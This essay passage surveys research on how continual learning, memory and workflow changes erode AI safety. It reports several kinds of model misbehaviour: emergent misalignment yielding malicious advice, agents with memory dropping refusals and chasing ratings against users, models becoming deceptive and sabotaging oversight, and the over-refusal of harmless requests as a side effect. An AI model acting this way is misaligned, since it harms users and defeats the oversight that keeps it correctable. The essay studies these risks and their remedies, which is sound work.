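If a model loses its refusals the way a network forgets an old task, the remedies for forgetting should help. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unforgotten Safety*. They used 10,000 examples to teach LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then trained it on 5,000 harmless maths problems. In a second version, a tenth of the new data was harmful. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the trained model answered unsafely.

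| Training method | Attack success after harmless maths | Attack success with 10% harmful data | Maths score after harmless training | Harmless requests refused, with 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 24.8% | 1.3% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | not tested | 23.8% | not tested |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 2.7% | 20.4% | 3.0% |
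| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 2.3% | 22.0% | 14.4% |

Dark experience replay keeps some of the old safety examples and the scores the safe model gave each possible next token, then trains the new model to reproduce those scores. For the maths task it kept only 250 examples. When it kept 50, attack success on the partly harmful data rose only from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent.

Learning without Forgetting, which keeps no old examples, worked well until a fifth of the data was harmful. Attack success then jumped to 55.6 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for replay, which does keep old examples. An operator whose users include attackers has a good reason to keep real safety examples.

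Dark experience replay kept the model close to its tested behaviour on attacks by making it less useful elsewhere, as the last column shows. The model refused 14.4 per cent of test requests that were harmless but sounded dangerous, so someone asking how to kill a stuck computer process might get no help.

The success of replay is consistent with models forgetting their safety training, but doesn't prove that they do. Qi and colleagues also mention the possibility that training a model to be helpful may directly conflict with training it to refuse. Replaying refusals would help in that case too, because some of the training would still favour refusal. The loss of safety also depended heavily on the task. Attack success was 6.2 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning to judge whether film reviews were positive, and 46.4 per cent after fine-tuning on code. An operator therefore can't assume that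 a rate of decline measured once will apply to the next month's data.

### When one safety fix undoes another

Updates meant to improve safety can also interfere with one another. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, November 2025) proposed small safety patches that a company could send to customers between major releases. Each patch is a learned prefix, the length of 50 tokens, that the software puts in front of every input. The model's weights stay frozen.

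A single patch worked fairly well, cutting the toxic rate from 100 to 43 per cent on 120 prompts chosen to provoke Llama-2-7B. Training the same patch further to reduce gender bias raised the toxic rate to 58 per cent. Replaying the old toxicity examples during this training did not lower that rate, though it did improve the bias scores. Adding a second patch after the first gave a toxic rate of 83 per cent, and averaging two separately trained patches gave 100 per cent, the same as with no patch.

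The bias patch on its own produced a toxic rate of zero, but the quality of the text deteriorated sharply, so Arif and colleagues warn against treating the zero rate as a success. A tester who measured only toxicity would have missed the deterioration and approved the model.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In the experiments so far, updates weakened refusals, but they can also change how a model responds to harmless requests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) builds on a discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

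The OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect with other kinds of bad advice. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Reinforcement learning could cause misalignment too. OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned in many of the subjects tested when a grader rewarded incorrect answers, even though it received only scores, not examples to copy.

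A coding assistant could learn insecure shortcuts because programmers accept them. Its training data would then resemble Betley's, and its behavior might change well beyond code. But several of Wang and colleagues' other results suggest that ordinary use is less dangerous than their synthetic data. Broad misalignment depended on how much of the training data was wrong. After training on text written by people, it appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, although it did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

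Training on about 200 examples of good behaviour fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. An operator could add those examples in a single update, but only after noticing the problem.

Emergent misalignment may be difficult to detect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 paper that produces the effect by steering instead of narrow training, points out that an affected model can still refuse direct requests for harm, so a test built from such requests could miss the problem. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions, so the choice of questions can decide whether a model passes. They partly predicted a model's scores on particular questions from its internal activity before the narrow training, which might help testers choose which ones to ask.

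Looking inside the model might give an earlier warning. The Oxford essay suggests identifying the internal features that produce refusals and checking that they survive each batch of updates, though it acknowledges that the tools for this don't yet exist. Wang and colleagues took a step in that direction with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they call a toxic persona, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the affected models. In some cases, the feature's activity gave a warning before misbehaviour appeared in the model's sampled answers.

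Later work supports the idea that training draws on something already in the model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found misalignment rates of about 17 to 35 per cent across several models and subjects. Features linked to manipulation, sarcasm and role-play grew stronger, while those linked to refusal and to helping people in a crisis grew weaker. Such features may still be unreliable warning signs if developers also train against them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that an earlier method penalised the features associated with misalignment, but a second pass through the training data got round the penalty. Its own method, which removes the relevant directions from the model's activity, still worked after a second pass.

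### Systems that change while their weights stay frozen

An operator might avoid all of this by freezing the weights and letting the service learn only through notes. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether that is safe. They studied systems that improve themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the order in which they call models and combine the answers), and used the term "misevolution" for unintended harmful changes.

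In one experiment, a coding agent built on the frozen model Qwen3-Coder-480B did three rounds of ordinary software repairs and wrote down strategies from its experience. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with those strategies in its input. It refused 54.4 per cent of the requests, down from 99.4 per cent before it had any memory, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The strategies came from fixing bugs, so there may have been no plainly dangerous note for an engineer to find and delete.

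Agents with memory also learned to chase good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they had earned. Several leading models followed the record against the user's interests in more than 60 per cent of cases. For example, a medical agent whose reassuring answers had earned good feedback told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. The same models made no unsafe choices when they had no memory. The researchers designed these records to expose the weakness, so the 60 per cent figure doesn't show how often real use would produce one.

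The researchers also let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations, testing it every ten rounds. The agent seemed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. It had just granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. By contrast, a model that trained itself on its own coding problems lost safety gradually, even though those problems contained nothing explicitly harmful.

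A limit on the effect of each update is hard to defend if one memory can change so much. But the collapse may have been less sudden than it looked, because each test had only ten questions. Even if the agent had answered all ten safely, the testers could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate was below about 26 per cent.

Changing the workflow also reduced safety. A program searched for the arrangement of model calls that solved the most coding problems, and the one it selected generated three answers and chose among them. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. Nothing in the arrangement looked dangerous, but the selection step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a request for malware was often the most harmful.

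The results for tools are alarming but less useful as evidence of change, because Shao and colleagues didn't compare them with results from the same agents before they began collecting tools. Agents that wrote a tool for one job and reused it on a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, and even the best model rejected only 7.3 per cent of outside tools containing hidden malicious code.

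Simple remedies helped but did not restore the original behaviour. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4 per cent. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow raised refusals only from 5.6 to 13.1 per cent.

### When a memory changes what a goal means

The agents with unsafe memories were failing at things they had previously done well. Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that memory could also change a system's behavior while leaving its stated values intact. A system applies its goals through its beliefs about the world, so a new belief can change what the goals require. Suppose an AI has the goal of being helpful, harmless and honest towards people, and it stores the conclusion that certain animals or AIs are people. It will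 now act very differently, even though its goal is the same.

The coding assistant could have the same problem in a more ordinary form. Its instructions might forbid it to delete customers' data without asking. If it saves a note that a certain database contains only test accounts, the rule would no longer stop it from deleting them. If the note is wrong, deleting those accounts would destroy real customers' data. A tester who asked the assistant about its rule would get the correct answer before and after it saved the note.

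Herd thinks companies will abandon the arrangement Drexler wanted for safety and add memory, because a worker who can't learn on the job is hard to employ. Like Drexler, he uses the example of a person who can't form new memories. Such a person may solve a hard problem brilliantly but still have to work out the office's filing rules again every morning.

Herd's evidence for changes in values is thin, as he acknowledges. It includes reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and wanted to survive, perhaps partly because of ChatGPT's memory, and of long conversations between models that drifted into radical statements. He hadn't investigated these reports closely. He proposes giving agents memory in simple text-based worlds and observing how their beliefs develop. One commenter saw such changes as the core mechanism of doom. Herd replied that aligning the underlying model still matters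 and that the outcome is hard to predict.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that an AI that is aligned when a company deploys it, or that schemes against the company only occasionally, might become a consistent schemer through updates to its long-term memory. Like Herd's argument, this describes how a system could change but doesn't measure how likely that is.

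### Is it enough to freeze the weights?

Freezing the weights isn't enough to keep a safety test valid if the system can still change its memory, instructions, tools or workflow. But it removes one source of change and makes the others easier to inspect. According to the Oxford essay, an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. An operator can also save a copy of the memory, test the model with it and restore it after an accident.

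If an assistant keeps notes between sessions, a test result applies to the model together with the memory it had during the test. If the assistant instead starts every session from the tested copy and discards its notes afterwards, the result doesn't expire through learning, but the assistant can't remember a correction from one day to the next. If it keeps separate notes for each of 100,000 users, the same weights will soon be running with 100,000 different memories. A test with an empty memory covers only each user's first session.

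## Can a model keep learning within limits that were tested in advance?

Engineers can prove that a small network will keep a minimum accuracy on an old task through any number of updates. For a large language model they can prove less, for example that the operator can always restore the released version. Other approaches limit which parts of a system can change or what its outputs can do. Each approach fixes only part of a service's scope, and none guarantees how a chatbot will behave while its weights keep changing.

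### A region of safe weights

Methods such as elastic weight consolidation usually reduce forgetting but give no guarantee. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead shows how to compute a region of weights around the trained model in which every setting meets a stated requirement. The model can then learn from any new data and still meet the requirement, as long as its weights stay in the region.

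The two-weight model used earlier to explain forgetting gives a simple example of such a region. After learning task A, its weights are (1, 1), which give the correct prediction of 2 for the input (1, 1). Suppose the operator requires this prediction to stay between 1.6 and 2.4. If each weight stays between 0.8 and 1.2, the prediction can't leave that range. The allowed weights form a square, and if a training step moves a weight outside its interval, the software moves it back to the nearest endpoint.

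Task B needs a prediction of 0 for the input (1, 0), so training lowers w1 until it reaches its limit of 0.8. Task A is safe, but the model has hardly learned task B. The weights (0, 2) would solve both tasks, but no box that protects task A can include both (0, 2) and (1, 1), because it would also include (0, 1), where task A's prediction falls to 1.

In a real network, the software passes intervals through the layers instead of single numbers. It uses the lowest and highest value of each weight to calculate the lowest and highest output of each unit, then uses those intervals as the inputs to the next layer. A test photo of a cat counts as correct only if the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other class. The share of photos that pass is a guaranteed minimum accuracy for every set of weights in the box. An optimiser widens the box while keeping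 this minimum above the operator's threshold.

To extend the guarantee from held-out test examples to new examples of the same kind, the operator subtracts a margin for chance:

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted probability of being wrong. With 10,000 examples and β at 5 per cent, the margin is 1.2 percentage points.

One test then covers every later update, even if an attacker chose the training data. Unlike the results of the safety tests in the previous section, this result stays valid as updates accumulate, because the box limits how far the weights can move in total. The result still applies only to requests like those in the test.

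Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this only on small sets of trainable weights. One experiment trained a network with two small convolutional layers to classify handwritten digits. Others trained only the last part of an image network, or a single layer that sorted the outputs of frozen language models into categories such as hate speech. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 seconds to compute the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

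Depth is a harder problem than time. The intervals grow looser with every layer, because the calculation combines extremes that no single set of weights could produce together. In a deep network, the early layers may be allowed to change so little that they are effectively frozen. Each new task also adds a box, and the model has to stay where all the boxes overlap. That overlap can only shrink unless the operator keeps old examples and computes a new region.

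Limits can leave more room for learning if the operator knows something about the next task. If the operator of the two-weight model knew that task B used only w1, they could fix w2 at 1 and let w1 move between 0.6 and 1.4. Task A would be just as safe, and task B's prediction could fall to 0.6 instead of 0.8. In the digit experiments, an ordinary box allowed an average accuracy of 20 per cent on the next task. This rose to 73 per cent when a few examples of that task were used to decide which weights should have room to move. An operator facing adaptive opponents seldom has such examples.

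The box guarantees only the tested behaviour that the operator wrote down as a requirement. A coding assistant could keep its guaranteed accuracy on old problems while learning an insecure shortcut for a library that the tests didn't cover.

### Learning inside the rounding error

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps each weight inside an interval, but it takes the intervals from the way the model was compressed. To save memory, developers often release a language model with each weight rounded to one of 16 levels, so that each weight takes four bits to store. Suppose the levels are 0.1 apart and a weight is stored as 0.3. Any value between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, so the operator can raise the weight to 0.34 in the running model without changing its rounded value.

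The running weights are

W = Ŵ + M × tanh(sBAᵀ)

where Ŵ holds the released weights and M holds each weight's distance to the nearer edge of its interval, less a small safety margin. A and B are the two thin tables that training adjusts, as in a LoRA adapter, and s is a fixed number. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, and the multiplication by M applies to each weight separately, so no training step can push a weight over the edge.

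Liu and colleagues prove that rounding the updated weights with the original settings returns the released file exactly, provided that the computer stores the weights precisely enough. They checked this on up to 24 billion weights at a time. It failed twice, each time for one weight out of 1.4 billion at the sixth update in a long sequence. The update is a separate file, and deleting it restores the released model.

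In experiments, compressed models from the Qwen and Gemma families learned 83 to 99 per cent of a set of real facts this way. Later updates still caused forgetting. After five of them, one model retained 19 per cent of what it had learned from the first, or 85 per cent when it also rehearsed old material. Each update also used up some of the room inside the intervals. In two runs with an 8-billion-weight model, the share of new facts learned fell over six updates from 76 to 38 per cent and from 82 to 45 per cent, even with rehearsal and with the room restored after every second update.

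To restore that room, the operator rounds the weights again and issues a new file, which is then a new release to evaluate. The repeated rounding lowered scores on four standard tests by an average of 0.8 points. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the cycle can continue indefinitely and whether the method can teach skills as well as facts. Most of their experiments were single runs.

An unchanged file doesn't show that the model's behaviour is unchanged. The intervals come from rounding, so nothing guarantees that the model behaves well inside them. In one run that had already gone wrong, the software moved every weight back into its interval, and the model still predicted text worse than random guessing would. Liu and colleagues therefore say that an auditor has to repeat the behavioural tests on the running model. Their method fixes none of the four parts of a service's scope. It can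 restore the exact version that people tested, which is valuable after an accident but doesn't prevent one.

### A frozen core with a small part that learns

The hate-speech classifiers in the safe-region experiments limit learning in another way. The language model is frozen, and the one trainable layer can only choose between two labels. Further training therefore can't add new tasks or outputs, such as writing malware, although the layer could still learn to flag the wrong comments.

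A small trainable part limits much less if the system writes text. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, trained LoRA adapters for narrow purposes and counted how many multiple-choice answers changed, both in the subject each adapter was meant for and elsewhere. These are the results for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model:

| Purpose of the update | Answers changed in that subject | Answers changed elsewhere | Share of all changes that were in the subject | Net change in accuracy elsewhere |
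|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% | +1.1 points |
| Legal questions | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% | +0.2 points |
| Filing science news under business | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% | −10.5 points |

Grouping the requests differently, without updating the model, changed 0.7 per cent of answers, so noise explains little of the change after the updates. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed most of the damage from the medical and legal updates, because new mistakes and new correct answers nearly cancelled out.

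In the news update's training questions, science was always option D and business was always option C. The model learned to choose C more often, even in subjects unrelated to news. Shuffling the options during training reduced the changes in other subjects from 21.8 to 7.9 per cent.

An external memory lets a system learn without changing the model's weights. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, proposes three layers that change at different speeds. Recent facts and users' preferences go into a memory outside the model, where an operator can correct or delete them. Stable patterns may eventually go into the weights, but only rarely and with tests that compare the new version with the old one. The third layer, between these two, is a set of rules about who may write to the memory, where each item came from, who can retrieve it and when it expires.

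For example, if the coding assistant's note about a renamed function proved correct in thousands of projects, the company could train the next release on it.

The objection is that notes can change behaviour too, as they did in the coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested. Abbas and colleagues recognise part of this danger and want tests for whether attackers can read or poison memory. Stricter checks on where a claim came from would keep out some lies, but the strategies that weakened the agent's refusals weren't lies.

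Abbas and colleagues also propose measuring drift as the share of test requests for which a new version of the system chooses a different kind of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. An assistant that switched from writing secure code to writing insecure code would score zero, because it answered both times. They acknowledge this gap and recommend scoring the content of answers separately.

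The strongest limit on self-updating services is on their actions. For example, a customer-service assistant might draft an explanation of a refund while separate software decides whether to pay it. Learning can change what the assistant writes but can't give it permission to spend money.

### A flight controller that learned in the air

NASA applied a limit of this kind to a neural network that kept learning while it helped to fly a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The network was meant to help a pilot keep control after an unexpected failure or damage. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes the flights.

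The controller worked in a loop:

1. A simple reference model calculated how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick. NASA based it on what pilots prefer.
2. The controller used a mathematical model of the undamaged aircraft to work out which control-surface movements would produce that response.
3. Sensors measured the actual response. If the aircraft was damaged, the two responses differed.
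4. The neural network adjusted its weights to reduce the difference and added a correction to the commands.

The network didn't need to know what had broken. Its objective was also myopic, since it only had to reduce the current error.

NASA ran the network on a separate research computer. The flight-critical computer monitored and limited the network's commands, and could disengage the network if it detected a problem. The weights could still change, but the limits restricted how much those changes could affect the aircraft.

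The engineers simulated two failures. In the first, they froze a stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that provide most of the control over pitch and roll. With one stuck, a command to raise the nose has only half its usual effect and also makes the aircraft roll, while a command to roll also changes its pitch. In the second, they made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small wings near the nose, reacted to the angle of the airflow. Pilots then flew in formation and tracked another aircraft, with and without the network, and rated how well their own aircraft handled.

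Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that learning increased the destabilised aircraft's margin of stability. According to Bosworth's summary, the weights moved in the right direction, and turbulence and sensor noise didn't harm the learning. The only safety disengagements followed very aggressive inputs from the pilot.

With the stabilator frozen, learning introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses keep amplifying each other. Bosworth noted that the pilot's adaptation interacted with the system's. This is a feedback loop like those in retrained prediction systems, but it developed within seconds. Limits on each command don't necessarily prevent it, because individually acceptable commands can form an unacceptable sequence.

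### Stating such limits for language

The flight engineers could describe acceptable behaviour with a few quantities, such as the size of a command, and measure them many times a second. They also knew the right response from the reference model. If the network failed, the aircraft still had a conventional controller.

A chatbot has no comparable set of numbers. Adding "not" to a sentence about a medicine barely changes the text but can reverse its meaning. The same paragraph about chemicals may be harmless in a teacher's hands and dangerous in someone else's. Software can easily cap a reply's length or block a listed package, but limiting harm requires another model, also fallible, to judge what is harmful.

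Usama and Qadir test only whether an update changed decisions it shouldn't have, so they don't have to define good behaviour. Before training, the developer declares which subject the update is meant to affect and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can change it later. After training, the old and new models both answer real requests from outside that subject. Any difference between their answers counts as leakage, even if the new answer is better.

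By the calculation used earlier for a clean safety test, 149 such requests with no changed decision are enough to rule out leakage of 2 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. In practice, developers check the results as they arrive and stop when they look good enough, which makes ordinary statistics misleading. In one simulation, recalculating an ordinary bound after every five requests led to wrongly approving 33 per cent of updates whose true leakage was exactly 2 per cent. Usama and Qadir use a test that allows for repeated checking, which needs 172 requests if no decision changes.

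Ordinary adapters leaked too much to pass at 5 per cent. They could pass when training also used a form of distillation that pulled the model towards its old decisions on a sample of unlabelled questions. This typically cut leakage three- to sevenfold. It preserved large intended changes, but one of the two main models lost part of a small gain in medicine.

All this worked for multiple-choice answers and similar decisions, but it failed for open conversation. Even without an update, grouping requests differently changed the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of the model's replies, so no update could pass a 5 per cent limit.

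The guarantees also weaken as updates accumulate. Leakage of up to 5 per cent per update could reach 100 per cent after 20 updates, which would take less than two days at the pace of Cursor's Tab. Every update needs its own test, with fresh requests if earlier results influenced which version the company kept. A service run this way is therefore periodically retrained rather than self-updating.

### Rules for systems that learn after release

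The European Union's AI Act already contains a version of the declared limit. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must show in an assessment before release that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in this assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), such a change requires a new assessment. But if a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications.

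Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For the hiring software, this would cover a model that learns from the careers of people it helped to select but has no data on how the rejected applicants would have done.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

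The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices seek advance approval for changes by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a heart-rhythm detector could plan to retrain it on recordings from new hospitals and release each version only if it still detected a stated share of dangerous rhythms. If the FDA approved the plan, the maker could release those versions without applying again, but a new use outside the plan would need its own review.

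Usama and Qadir point out that the European and American rules both depend on evidence that an update changed behaviour only where the developer declared it would. Their own results suggest that ordinary training often fails that test. A declaration can also be so broad that it limits little. For example, any update would comply with a declaration that any answer might change.

Wilf-Townsend's *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Lawfare, 2025) examines gaps in rules for general-purpose models. The AI Act and California's SB 53 use the amount of computing power used in training to identify models that need closer attention. That figure and a pre-release audit both become less informative if a model can gain abilities afterwards. If each user's copy learns separately, there may eventually be as many models as users.

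Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race, a software company that adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent whose daily use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but may have had no way to detect it, and the developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls the model.

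This problem is less severe for a service like Tab, where one company controls the weights that everyone uses and can log every update. It is much worse if users train copies on their own computers. Regulators might then want to monitor individual copies, which Wilf-Townsend warns could intrude on users' privacy. He also suggests that regulators could regulate how developers allow their models to change. A developer could comply by building limits on updates into a model before release, but a user with full access to the weights could remove those limits.
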